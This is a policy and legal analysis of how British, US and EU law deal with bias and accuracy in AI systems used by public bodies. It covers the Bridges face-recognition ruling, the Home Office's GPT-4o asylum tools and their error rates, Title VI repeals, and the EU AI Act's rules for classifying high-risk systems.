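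He could not settle the question from his figures because he did not know how many men and women had walked past the cameras. If 300,000 men and 200,000 women had, the software would have produced about four false alerts per 10,000 people of either sex. With 400,000 men and 100,000 women, the rates would have been about three for men and eight for women. To protect privacy, the system immediately deleted the data of anyone it did not match, so the force could not recover the true numbers. The court accepted this but held that the software might still be biased and needed testing.

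An agency that does not record who uses its assistant has the same problem with its live data, but not with test questions it writes itself.

### The vendor's refusal

Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, explained that face recognition can make more errors with groups that are scarce in its training data. The force did not know what data NEC had used. Paul Roberts, who worked for the supplier, said the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not reveal its exact makeup or sources, which he described as commercially sensitive. Jain replied that Roberts's description was not enough to rule out bias.

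The court did not decide which of them was right. It observed that the force had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit, and had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software had no unacceptable bias. The company's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not discharge the force's duty, which the force could not delegate. The duty applied even though the force was still testing the system, and the judges thought that information about bias was, if anything, more important before and during a trial.

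Bridges also won on two other grounds, privacy and data protection. The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. According to Professional Security, a senior South Wales officer responded that nothing in the judgment fundamentally undermined the police's use of face recognition.

### What the ruling means for buyers

An agency can pay a laboratory to test a product, but it has to examine the results itself. A seller's promise that its assistant is unbiased might help the agency recover money later, but is unlikely to satisfy the duty. Goulding (2021), *Bridges v South Wales Police*, written by a lawyer at Liberty, which supported Bridges, draws the same lesson that an authority cannot rely on a lack of information. British buyers who meet the trade secrecy that American city staff described to Johnson and colleagues must therefore get their evidence some other way.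 The best time to insist on a right to test is before signing, while the seller still wants the contract.

The duty also continues after the purchase, so an agency has to check again when the supplier changes the model. NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm once a year, and suppliers of language models may change theirs more often.

The ruling does not settle how much testing is enough. Authorities must take "reasonable steps", which depend on the context, so a council with a chatbot about library hours can presumably do less than a department whose software summarises asylum interviews. The court did not set a sample size, specify how large a gap between groups is unacceptable or decide whether a seller's own test report could ever suffice.

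The court also did not say that a buyer must see the training data. Its reference to independent verification suggests that testing the product could be enough. That would help buyers of language models, because even if a developer handed over trillions of words of training text, reading them would reveal little about how the assistant answers Minh.

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NEC's software and found no significant differences by sex or ethnicity when the match threshold was 0.6 or higher. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black people more often. Because the buyer could choose the threshold, even full access to the seller's data would not have shown whether the software treated groups differently in use.

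Government guidance adds procedures but sets no minimum standard that a system must meet. Guidelines from June 2020 on buying AI advise departments to assess a system's likely effects before they invite bids, and to ask bidders how they will deal with bias. The *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, tells officials to involve procurement staff from the start and keep meaningful human control. Central departments are also supposed to use an online register to describe tools that affect the public. The register includes an entry for GOV.UK Chat.

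### The visa-sorting tool

The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, also faced a dispute over software and equality in 2020. From 2015 it used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red, based partly on a list officials kept of nationalities that raised the rating. Red applications received closer scrutiny, and officers refused more of them.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology in public services. They argued that the tool discriminated by race and that its ratings were self-reinforcing, because refusing applicants of one nationality could justify rating later applicants from the same country as riskier. The Home Office agreed to withdraw the tool in August 2020, a few days before the Bridges ruling, and promised to redesign it. It did not admit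 discrimination, and the case ended without a judgment.

### The asylum pilots

The Home Office now uses two tools built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to help caseworkers with asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the applicant's country, using the department's own policy notes. Policy Search is an ordinary information assistant, but Case Summarisation affects the decision more directly because it summarises the applicant's own evidence for the person who will judge it.

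The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots that ran between May and December 2024:

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60 in the first phase, 45 in the second | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
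| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

The Home Office chose offices that were available rather than a representative sample, and caseworkers logged their own cases. In a dip sample, decisions made with and without the tools were of similar quality.

That comparison favoured the summary tool because specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The finding that quality did not suffer therefore gives little idea of what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty summary.

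Among caseworkers who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. Critics often quote this figure, which represents about six people because only 26 answered the survey. A more practical complaint was that the summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot simple.

The evaluation contains very little about equal quality across groups. For the summary tool, it compared the outcomes of claims only for the most common nationality and found no significant difference. By the evaluation's own account, the pilot was too small to test every characteristic. For policy search, outcomes were similar across nationalities. But the evaluation does not break down the 9% by nationality, and it gives no results by language. Similar outcomes are also weak evidence of equal quality, since a caseworker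 may notice a bad summary and correct for it, or reach the same decision for other reasons.

An applicant's language could affect the accuracy of the summaries even though the transcripts are in English, because many applicants speak through interpreters and the tool summarises the interpreter's words. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, argues that a model trained largely on English and Western sources is more likely to misread such interviews. That is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it. The department could run one without much difficulty. If it checked about 220 summaries from each of two language groups, it would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a difference between a 9% rate of faulty summaries in one group and an 18% rate in the other.

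### After the rollout

The Home Office gave all asylum caseworkers an AI tool for searching policy in July 2025 and another for summarising interviews in April 2026. Between April and July 2026, its specialists checked 203 summaries from live use. Of these, 22% failed a first review, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an October 2026 report from EIN, an immigration law network. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or about 15% of the original sample.

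If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate at the first review would lie between about 17% and 28%. Even the 15% figure is higher than the pilot's 9%, but the department seems to have changed what it counts. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the marking form, which the department explained in reply to an information request. A summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it left out important facts, but a low score for omissions does not by itself fail it.

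This is a serious weakness. If an applicant mentions two arrests and the summary includes only the first, the summary could still pass, because everything in it is true and it may help a caseworker get to know the case. The pilot had removed summaries for missing information. Under that standard, the live failure rate might have been even higher, or it might have been lower if many summaries failed only because they were unhelpful.

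Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of cases. That figure relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases over four months, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The size of the sample matters more than the percentage. A properly random sample of 203 gives a fair idea of the overall error rate whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000, but it is far too small to compare applicants from a dozen countries. The department has published no such comparison.

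Policy search now gets even less scrutiny. In April 2026, the minister for border security and asylum told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that experts were still testing the tool. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to EIN. Caseworkers can still report errors to a dedicated inbox, but Illingworth found that the inbox for summaries had received seven reports in four months. If the failure rate was anywhere near 15%, most bad summaries must have gone unreported.

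### The government and its critics

The government's main answer is that people decide asylum claims. A spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) described the tools as aids for finding information in interview records and policy documents. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, and that regular quality reviews check whether they have considered it.

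Illingworth sees a tension in this position, because the 23 minutes the tool saved came from transcript review, and caseworkers may have saved them by reading less of the transcripts. A good summary might also help someone read the full transcript faster, and some pilot users described it as a refresher. The pilot did not measure how much of the transcript they read. In any case, the Court of Appeal has held that a human check does not replace an inquiry into bias. Human review may also be weakest when staff are under pressure. EIN reports that the borders inspector found asylum decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable level" as the department cleared its backlog.

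The department also points to its equality assessments. Norris (2026), in an earlier *Asylum* answer, stated that it had completed one for each tool before the pilots. A week later another Home Office minister, Tapp (2026), told Parliament in *Asylum* that the department intended to publish updated versions "in due course". According to Illingworth, it had not done so by late October. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the department had earlier refused to give Foxglove the assessment for the summary tool. However, the Home Office (2025) did publish an equality assessment of live face recognition in immigration enforcement.

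*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) argues that the Home Office cannot demonstrate compliance with the equality duty without a published assessment. This slightly overstates the requirement, because section 149 does not require publication and the department could show the assessment to a court. But having an assessment would not guarantee success, since South Wales Police had written one in April 2017 and still lost in *Bridges*. A court would want to know what the Home Office had found out about errors for different groups. The department's own evaluation called for monitoring whether the tools affected groups differently. If it gave the tools to every caseworker without doing so, it would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

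Critics also object that applicants cannot correct the summary because they do not receive it. The department does not specifically tell them that it has used AI. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers as part of a campaign against the tools, concluded that parts of this practice are probably unlawful. No court has ruled on the tools. The group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* adds that the department has not put either tool on the public register or brought them into line with the *AI Playbook*. The Home Office replied that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

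A fall in asylum decisions is weak evidence that the tools don't save time, because staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect the number of decisions. Open Rights Group, one of the critics, reports that monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and therefore questions whether the tools save time at all.

Open Rights Group wants both tools suspended and independently audited. The Home Office has no plans for such an audit but has promised to publish updated evaluations. The borders inspector had already found that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". While choosing topics for next year's inspections, the inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information, but had not confirmed an investigation as of late October.

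### What the welfare department disclosed

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has released some evidence of the kind missing for the asylum tools. It uses a machine-learning model to choose which requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to check for fraud. In 2024 it gave the Public Law Project, a legal charity, a redacted fairness analysis in response to an information request.

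The analysis compared how the model treated different groups and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had not tested for bias by race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. It decided that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate, partly because staff make the final decision on each claim.

Unlike South Wales Police, DWP had looked for differences between groups and recorded an unwelcome result. But it withheld details of which groups the model singled out, saying fraudsters could exploit them. Outsiders cannot judge whether its decision to continue was reasonable without knowing the size and direction of the differences. The Home Office would find it harder to make the same argument about asylum summaries, because nobody could cheat the system by learning that the tool makes more mistakes with interviews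 in Tigrinya than in Arabic.

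## American civil rights law on language, disability and health services

South Wales Police broke British law by failing to check its software for bias, but American federal law does not generally require a state benefits office to make such checks. It prohibits an office that takes federal money from discriminating by race or national origin. For decades, federal regulations also prohibited practices that had a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent, but several departments have repealed those regulations since 2025. Elena, who got the wrong deadline in Spanish, would now usually have to prove that the agency meant to treat her worse. Claimants have to prove less under some health care rules, disability law and some state laws.

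### How language came under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination on the ground of race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal financial assistance. Recipients include state benefits agencies, public schools and most hospitals. Title VI does not cover services that the federal government runs itself, such as America.gov. It rarely applies to a company that sells an assistant, because payment for a product is not financial assistance. But a recipient agency may not discriminate through its contractors, so it remains responsible for what it buys.

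Title VI of the Civil Rights Act doesn't mention language. The Supreme Court connected language to national origin in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), a case about some 1,800 Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco who got no help with English and could not follow their lessons. The court held that giving them the same teachers and textbooks as other pupils was not equal treatment. It relied on a federal regulation that prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect, even if unintended.

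In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the court made that regulation much harder to use. Alabama offered its driving licence test only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued on behalf of people who could not take it. Five of the nine justices ruled that private individuals could not sue under the effects regulations, which left only the federal government able to enforce them. They also held that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and the court no longer followed the broader reading in *Lau*. They did not decide whether Alabama's policy was discriminatory or whether the regulations were valid.

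Federal investigators used a three-step test for disparate impact. If an assistant gave the right deadline in 95% of English conversations but 80% of Spanish ones, investigators would first establish that the gap harmed people of a particular national origin. The agency using the assistant would then have to justify the practice, perhaps by the staff time it saved. Even with that justification, the agency would be found in violation if a less harmful alternative, such as fixed Spanish wording checked by a translator, would save about as much time.

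### The repeals of 2025 and 2026

In 2000 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English to their own services and to the programmes they funded. The country has nearly 28 million such people, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Shifting Priorities*. Justice Department guidance from 2002 told recipients of federal money to consider how many of these people they served and how often, how important the service was, and what resources they had.

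On 1 March 2025, the Trump Administration's *Executive Order 14224* (2025) made English the official language and revoked Clinton's order, but it does not require agencies to change any service or stop producing material in other languages. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance three weeks later, and the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own in July 2026, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

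In a July 2025 memo, the Attorney General went further than the president's order. Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’* reports that the Attorney General asked agencies to consider offering some programmes only in English and to label the English version of any document as authoritative. The Attorney General also encouraged them to consider AI for the translation they still needed. The memo therefore favours more machine translation while the government is applying less pressure to check whether people with limited English get good service. America.gov, which opened more than a year later, nevertheless accepts questions in Spanish and French.

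Members of Congress Chu, Meng and Vargas (2025) asked the Justice Department how it would decide which multilingual services were "non-essential". For benefits, the answer could depend on whether an agency treats explaining a deadline as part of the service or as an optional extra.

The administration separately repealed the disparate-impact regulations. In April 2025 Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". On 10 December the Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations with immediate effect. The Department of Homeland Security followed on 22 June 2026 (PolicyRisk's *DHS Trims Title VI Rules to Match New Directive*) and the Department of Labor on 2 July (National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026)). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced its repeal on 23 July, and the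 Department of Education repealed its rules the same month.

These departments fund much of the work that states might use an assistant for. The Department of Labor pays for administering unemployment insurance, and HHS funds Medicaid and cash assistance. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, concludes that people with disparate-impact claims are now "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

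### The arguments over the repeals

The administration's main legal argument is that departments cannot prohibit by regulation what Congress permitted by statute. The Department of Justice relies on *Sandoval*, in which the Supreme Court said the effects regulations were in "considerable tension" with its earlier decisions. It also cites a 2024 ruling that courts must find a statute's single best meaning without deferring to an agency. This argument is strong, although the Court in *Sandoval* assumed the regulations were valid without ruling on the point.

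The department also argues that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to monitor their results by race and then favour some groups to even out those results, which the constitution generally forbids. That objection applies less well to a faulty assistant, because correcting Elena's deadline would take nothing away from Ruth, the fluent English speaker, and an agency can test its Spanish answers without recording anyone's race. The department's complaint about the cost of such checks does apply, but an agency has to test any assistant it buys anyway.

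The administration wants its language policy to promote assimilation and cut administrative costs, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump’s Executive Order*. AI assistants weaken the cost argument because using one to answer in a second language costs far less than hiring bilingual staff. Most of the remaining expense is checking the answers.

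Critics reply that intent is the wrong test. Public Advocates, a civil rights law firm, argues that officials rarely leave a record of racial hostility, so families will find intent nearly impossible to prove. NHeLP, which campaigns on health care for people with low incomes, expects harmful effects to become harder to identify and correct. In a joint statement with other civil rights groups, the National Center for Youth Law (2026) called on the Education Department to restore its rules. Software makes intent even harder to prove, because perhaps nobody chose to give Ruth and Elena different answers.

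It is less clear how much protection people have lost in practice. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement of the effects regulations since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". In the fiscal years 2020 to 2024, it had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews, some of them concerning intentional discrimination, and it made about 21,600 awards over roughly the same period. But the possibility of losing federal money may have influenced agencies that were never investigated.

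The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost about 75% of its lawyers between January 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026). Even a claimant with good evidence of intent may therefore struggle to get the federal government to act.

### The litigation so far

In 2024, before Trump returned to office, a federal judge in Louisiana permanently blocked the Justice Department and the Environmental Protection Agency from enforcing the effects regulations in that state, as Earthjustice's *As GOP AGs Target Title VI, 40+ Groups Rally* describes.

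The repeals might be open to challenge because the departments did not let the public comment first. The Justice Department relied on an exception for rules about grants, benefits and contracts, and the law firm Nelson Mullins notes that HHS and the Education Department also skipped public comment. No court appears to have ruled on the Title VI repeals by late 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over a parallel change in lending on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

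A successful challenge to the Title VI repeals would do little for Elena in the short term, because it would restore regulations that only the government can enforce, and the present government does not want to enforce them.

### What Title VI still requires

Title VI still prohibits intentional discrimination, and private individuals can sue over it. Under the July 2025 memo, language can still matter when an agency deliberately uses it as a proxy for national origin. An earlier Justice Department notice, which Slator quotes, stated that refusing language help "can be evidence of discrimination" in some circumstances.

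A measured quality gap can still serve as evidence. The Department of Justice left in place a rule that recipients should have data available on the extent to which members of minority groups benefit from their programmes. It also accepts that the government and private litigants may use unequal results to help prove intent to discriminate. Courts also look for other signs of intent, such as a history of discrimination, unexplained departures from normal procedure and what officials said at the time.

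Showing that an agency knew about the gap isn't enough to prove intent. In a 1979 case on hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that officials must have acted because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. If an agency's files show that managers knew the Spanish answers were poor and didn't fix them in order to save money, Elena would probably lose. She would have a much better case if a manager had written that Spanish speakers should be discouraged from claiming.

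An intent standard gives American agencies an awkward incentive not to test their assistants. An agency that never tests has less to explain in court than one that found a gap and did nothing, so its lawyers might prefer not to know about any gaps. Under the British duty, by contrast, an authority is at risk if it never tests.

### Health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination based on race, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money or are run by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). State Medicaid agencies, most hospitals and many insurers must comply, but an office that handles only food stamps generally does not have to.

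HHS issued regulations under this law in 2024. Section 92.201 requires organisations to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access, including free, accurate and timely language help. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to someone's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original is complex or technical. If Elena's benefit were Medicaid, a machine translation of her reporting deadline would clearly need this review.

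It is less certain how the rule applies to a language model that reads English guidance and answers in Spanish, but an agency would be safer assuming that it does apply. The regulations define machine translation broadly, as instant automated translation of text between languages, and the review is meant to catch the kind of error Elena received. A seller could still argue that the model composes its own answer and does not translate.

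No translator can check each answer in the seconds before it appears, so an agency would have to use pre-approved Spanish wording for deadlines, documents and appeals, and send other important questions to bilingual staff.

Section 92.210 bars organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", meaning tools that support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race or national origin as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. An assistant that helps nurses decide who needs urgent treatment would be covered. One that explains how to renew Medicaid probably would not be, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

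The duty to look for such inputs suits older software better than language models. A risk calculator may have a box for race, but a patient can mention her birthplace to an assistant in passing. In the MIT experiment on biographies, a few sentences of this kind changed some models' answers. A hospital that searched only for a field labelled "race" could miss the same effect in its own assistant.

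Both sections survived a lawsuit against the 2024 regulations. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the provisions on gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists neither section among those provisions and confirms that the rest of the regulations remain in force. In June 2026 HHS promised to keep enforcing the regulations' protections on race, national origin and disability.

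The repeal of HHS's Title VI effects rules the following month may have made both sections easier to challenge, although it did not amend them. Section 1557 takes its ban on national origin discrimination from Title VI. If that ban covers only intentional discrimination, a hospital could argue that HHS has no power to require human review from an organisation that did not intend to discriminate. *Sandoval* creates a similar obstacle to private lawsuits. A patient's most direct route is therefore a complaint to HHS, which can order an organisation to correct its practices but does not normally award compensation.

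### Disability access

Disability law comes closer to requiring equal quality. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments to communicate with disabled people as effectively as with others. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 imposes the same duty on recipients of federal funding. The Justice Department restated this duty in 2025 while withdrawing its language guidance.

A public agency's chatbot must also work with the equipment disabled people use. Justice Department regulations from 2024 adopt the WCAG 2.1 AA technical standard for state and local government websites and apps, including those that contractors supply. Someone who cannot use a mouse must be able to operate the chat window from a keyboard, and a blind person's screen reader must announce each new reply. As issued, the regulations set deadlines of April 2026 for larger governments and April 2027 for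 smaller ones. HHS issued similar regulations for organisations it funds but postponed its deadlines in May 2026, so buyers need to confirm which dates now apply.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act similarly requires federal agencies to buy accessible technology, and sellers commonly supply a report on how well their product meets each part of the standard. Nothing equivalent exists for the quality of answers in Spanish.

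An assistant can meet these technical standards and still give bad answers, because WCAG 2.1 AA does not test whether a reply is correct and sets no maximum reading level. The duty to communicate effectively is broader. A deaf person whose first language is American Sign Language may write English much as Minh does, and could complain if the assistant served her worse as a result. She would not have to prove hostility to obtain a court order, but damages usually require proof that the agency knew of the problem and was deliberately indifferent. Minh could receive the same incomplete answer to the same question and have no comparable federal claim.

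### State laws

Some states let people sue over discriminatory effects. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, passed after *Sandoval*, prohibits state and local government from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour, national origin or gender, and courts can award actual damages. California prohibits discrimination in programmes that the state runs or funds, and its regulations extend to discriminatory effects. Individuals can ask a court to stop a violation but cannot claim damages under the California statute.

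California also requires state agencies to provide bilingual staff and translated material where at least 5% of the people they serve speak a particular other language. New York requires its agencies to translate vital documents into the 12 most common languages. These laws set out which languages an agency must offer, but they are less useful when an agency offers Spanish and its answers in Spanish are wrong.

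States' newer AI laws often do not cover assistants that only provide information. Colorado's 2024 act, as passed, regulated AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions in areas such as health care and government services. It exempted chatbots that only answered questions, if they had a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. California requires health providers to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their care, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. The notice must also explain how to reach a person, which would help Elena more than a disclaimer alone.

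The federal government is also trying to limit state regulation. In January 2026 the Attorney General set up a group to challenge state AI laws, explaining in the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) that 50 different regimes would burden start-ups. General civil rights laws such as the one in Illinois are a less obvious target. But Trump's order on disparate-impact liability also told the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose it.

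### Elena's possible claims

Elena's options depend on where she lives and which benefit she receives:

| Route | Whom she could pursue | What she would have to show | Likely result if she succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit under Title VI | An agency that receives federal money | The agency intentionally treated her worse because of her national origin | Compensation for financial loss, or an order to change the practice |
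| Title VI complaint to HHS or the Labor Department | An agency that the department funds | Intentional discrimination, now that both departments have repealed their effects rules | Changes at the agency, rarely money for her |
| Complaint to HHS under Section 1557 | A state Medicaid agency or other health body | It did not take reasonable steps to give her meaningful access, or skipped a required human review | Changes at the agency, rarely money for her |
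| Lawsuit under the Illinois Civil Rights Act | A state or local agency in Illinois | The assistant had a discriminatory effect connected to national origin | Actual damages or a court order |
| Lawsuit under California's civil rights law | A programme that California runs or funds | The assistant had a discriminatory effect on a protected group | A court order, but no damages |

Congress has removed states' immunity from Title VI lawsuits, so Elena could seek damages from a state agency in federal court, which the Michigan claimants in *Cahoo* could not do. Compensation would probably be limited to the benefits she lost. In a 2022 disability case, the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress under two similar laws, and its reasoning also applies to Title VI.

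In Illinois she could bring her claim without proving intent, but one wrong answer would not prove a discriminatory effect. She would need test results or records showing that Spanish speakers got worse answers than English speakers, and the agency might hold the only copies. She would also have to connect Spanish with national origin, which is easier than connecting Minh's uncertain English with a particular country.

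If a federal agency ran the assistant, Title VI would not apply and she would be very unlikely to win damages for discrimination. None of the routes in the table would normally let her recover money from the company that built the assistant.

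## The EU AI Act and assistants in public services

American civil rights law applies to an agency whatever software it uses. The EU AI Act also regulates the software, and its strictest rules short of a ban apply only to *high-risk* systems. An assistant that helps officials judge a benefit claim can be high-risk, and its seller then has duties on data, accuracy and bias. Telling the public when to report a pay rise probably doesn't make an assistant high-risk, although Elena lost her benefits because of a wrong answer to that question.

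Most of the Act's duties fall on the *provider*, which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer*, usually the agency, uses the system. Providers based outside the EU, including American suppliers, must comply if they sell there (Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

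### How the Act classifies a system

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. (A separate route covers the safety parts of products.) Point 5(a) of the annex covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 7 covers migration, including lie detectors, risk scores for travellers and tools for identifying people. Point 7(c) matters most for assistants because it covers systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.

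A system on the list can still escape through a filter in Article 6(3). The provider may treat it as not high-risk if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
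- prepares for an assessment without materially influencing its outcome

The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. The filter never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically uses personal data to evaluate matters such as their finances, health or behaviour.

The fullest guide to these rules is *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission considers that a system with a listed purpose stays on the high-risk list even if an official makes the final decision. This is stricter than the US federal test, under which agencies have excluded systems because the AI was not the "principal basis" of a decision. The draft classifies software that flags benefit applications for a fraud check as high-risk, even though a caseworker handles the application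 after that, so Amsterdam's Smart Check would have been high-risk.

### Chatbots for caseworkers

The draft includes several examples close to the assistants that agencies are buying:

| System | The Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits | High-risk |
| Chatbot that gives a caseworker facts about an applicant for health benefits, such as age | Exempt under the filter |
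| Tool that points a caseworker to relevant laws and internal guidelines | Could be exempt as preparatory |
| Summaries of medical reports for a decision on health benefits | Exempt if the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports |
| Translation of benefit applications written in a foreign language | Exempt |
| Translations or neutral summaries of asylum interviews | Exempt |
| Answers to migrants' frequently asked questions | Not on the list at all |

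The legal chatbot is high-risk because it applies the rules to a person, and its answer can determine the caseworker's decision. A caseworker handling Minh's late report could type three different kinds of question into the same window within a minute. "Did he meet the deadline, given that he left out the payslips?" is a legal question about his case. "On what date did we receive his report?" is a factual question, and "Where are the rules on incomplete reports?" is a request for general material.

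An assistant's classification depends on the provider's intended use, as shown by its instructions, contracts and sales material. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Providers also can't avoid the classification by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts, because a module that only retrieves facts loses its exemption if it belongs to an assistant that also steers the decision on eligibility.

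Britain is outside the EU, but under the Act the Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews would probably be exempt if the department presented them as neutral, even though many have failed checks in live use. The Commission withdraws the exemption from tools that introduce elements missing from the applicant's statements, but it doesn't make clear whether this covers tools that invent material by mistake or only those designed to add it. It also doesn't discuss summaries that leave something out, such as an arrest.

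The Home Office's policy search tool is harder to classify because pointing caseworkers to the department's country notes looks preparatory, but the Commission counts analysis of country information as part of examining an asylum claim if it is relevant to the decision. A tool that answered whether a particular applicant would be safe in a particular city would almost certainly be high-risk.

### Assistants for the public

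According to the Commission, an immigration assistant that answers applicants' common questions, guides them to the right form, books appointments or reports the status of an application falls outside point 7(c), because it serves the applicant and doesn't help the authority examine anyone's eligibility.

The draft contains no equivalent example for benefits, but the same reasoning should apply to general information about them, since explaining a reporting deadline neither evaluates a person's eligibility nor grants or reclaims anything. The assistant that misled Elena would therefore be outside point 5(a). So would one that only answered questions about tax relief, which the Commission doesn't count as a benefit or service.

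"Do I qualify?" is a more difficult question. Suppose Elena types in her income, rent and number of children, and the assistant replies that she is not entitled to housing benefit. Point 5(a) covers systems intended to evaluate eligibility, and in the Commission's view it applies even if nobody uses the result to grant or refuse the benefit. The draft also treats a system that checks people's eligibility for cancer screening before inviting them as high-risk. A wrong "no" can do as much harm as a refusal, and if Elena never applies, no official will see the mistake. Kearney and colleagues tested this kind of answer and found that models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits.

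On the other hand, the Commission describes evaluating eligibility as a step that normally comes before an authority's decision, and here the authority has nothing to decide. Elena can ignore the answer and apply. The Commission also excludes from point 5(a) a system that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support services and pre-fill their applications, because it is not intended to evaluate eligibility.

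The wording of point 5(a) seems to favour treating a personal eligibility check as high-risk, but no example in the draft settles the question. The filter might not exempt such a system, since working out someone's entitlement from their finances could well be profiling. Until the Commission or a court clarifies this, a cautious agency can either have the assistant explain the criteria without applying them or buy the system as if it were high-risk.

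Rather oddly, the Act's full requirements apply to a chatbot that gives legal answers to a trained caseworker, who may notice a mistake, but not to one that gives the same rules to a member of the public, who probably won't. This follows from the Act's focus on what authorities decide, but it leaves out people who lose money by acting on bad information.

### How much weight the draft carries

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy) gives that deadline as 2 February. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have published it by late November,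 since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the Commission's latest steps on the Act without mentioning a final version.

Even the final version will not bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it. A seller that departs from it would need to document a well-argued case for doing so, and a buyer can ask to see that documentation before signing.

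### When the agency becomes the provider

An agency that builds an assistant under its own name, as the Government Digital Service did in Britain, is the provider and takes on the provider's duties if the system is high-risk. An agency can also become a provider by accident, because Article 25 gives that role to anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a department that licenses a general chatbot for drafting emails could become its provider by telling caseworkers to ask it whether applicants qualify.

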